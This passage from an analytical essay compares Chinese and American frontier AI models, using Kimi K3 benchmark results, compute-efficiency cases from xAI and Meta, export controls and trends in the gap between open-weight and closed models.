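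Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did very well on web design but poorly on attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. American developers' safeguards block many cyber requests to the public versions of their most capable models, so a rival could collect few answers to such requests. But Moonshot may have put more effort into web design.

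A leader can respond by restricting access to its models' outputs, whether or not it keeps its methods secret. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, and a developer can keep its best model for itself or for selected customers. Both measures make the product less useful or reduce sales. They would not stop rivals altogether, because models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own to reason well across many kinds of task. Epoch AI expects compute-poor developers to need their own environments and training runs to achieve this.

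### Developers with plenty of compute and no lead

Compute alone does not determine the lead, because the largest training runs do not always produce the best models. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 2.6 points higher. Six and a half months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about 1/86 of its compute. The formula predicts a lag of 21 months for an 86-fold deficit.

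Its predecessor, Grok 3, had a similar problem. On the slightly earlier version of the index in Epoch AI's country comparison, Grok 3 scored 138.7 with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, scored 141.6 with about a tenth of the compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a reasoning model, which explains some of its advantage. xAI's extra compute did not make up for this difference in method, which is evidence that methods matter.

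Epoch AI considers both Grok models inefficient for their size. The regression on 809 models had suggested that xAI was 13 times as efficient as small developers, but its data ended before Grok 4, and the estimate was so uncertain that xAI may have had no advantage.

Meta fell behind and then largely recovered. It had far more chips than DeepSeek, but its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 132.7 on the same version of the index, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed seven months earlier. Meta used only 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Maverick, less than DeepSeek used for R1, so it fell behind partly because it failed to turn a large stock of chips into a good large model. Meta also reportedly discussed abandoning its much bigger Llama 4 Behemoth in favour of a closed model.

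Meta then hired many researchers for a new laboratory, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark. The model scored 155.1, about what the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had scored two months earlier. Later that month Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Within a year Meta, a compute-rich developer, had gone from well behind the leaders to ahead of the leading open-weight models. New staff and methods probably explain the improvement, but a compute-poor developer might not have been able to use them as effectively.

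xAI and Meta both had plenty of compute and failed to lead, but no Chinese developer has come closer than four months to the American frontier in Epoch AI's comparison since 2023. One would expect this pattern if a developer needs both a great deal of compute and the knowledge to use it in order to lead. However, the sample is small, with only a few developers over three years. Export controls also restrict Chinese companies' access to chips, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of compute from that of other differences between the two countries.

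### Whether the gap is widening

Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening." Epoch AI gives reasons to expect this. American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls and weaker domestic chip production hold Chinese developers back. Leading laboratories can also run more copies of better models to speed up their research. However, Chinese companies can rent foreign chips through cloud services or smuggle them in, and their domestic suppliers may eventually catch up. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

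Measurements of how far open models have lagged behind closed ones show no consistent trend. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI's average lag then rose from three months to four, while UK AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

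Kimi K3 seemed to be the strongest evidence that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a front-end coding test run by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's general text leaderboard, at a 40 per cent lower price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had done economically valuable work with R1, whereas K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could handle many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

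On harder tests, however, K3 trailed American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so in an average of 20 cases. K3 also trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

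scaling01 estimated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Extending the trends leads to opposite forecasts. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On Epoch AI's index they would never do so, and would take until about March 2027 to match Mythos Preview. That would be 11 months after Anthropic announced it, the same lag as the formula gives for a tenfold compute deficit, although the 90 per cent range runs from about nine to 14 months.

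Some of the disagreement may arise because the Artificial Analysis index has a maximum of 100 and Epoch AI's has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues showed that differences eventually disappear on a measure with a ceiling. On a measure without one, they persist unless scores rise more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which grows extremely slowly. Capability scales like Epoch AI's rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a widening compute gap would keep widening the gap in score. But the ceiling is probably not the whole explanation, because scaling01 converted the Artificial Analysis scores to an unlimited scale and still found faster recent progress at Moonshot and Zhipu.

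The most recent results again depend on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Epoch AI's cyber index and UK AISI's tasks are different tests, so the longer cyber lag in October does not show that the gap had widened since July.
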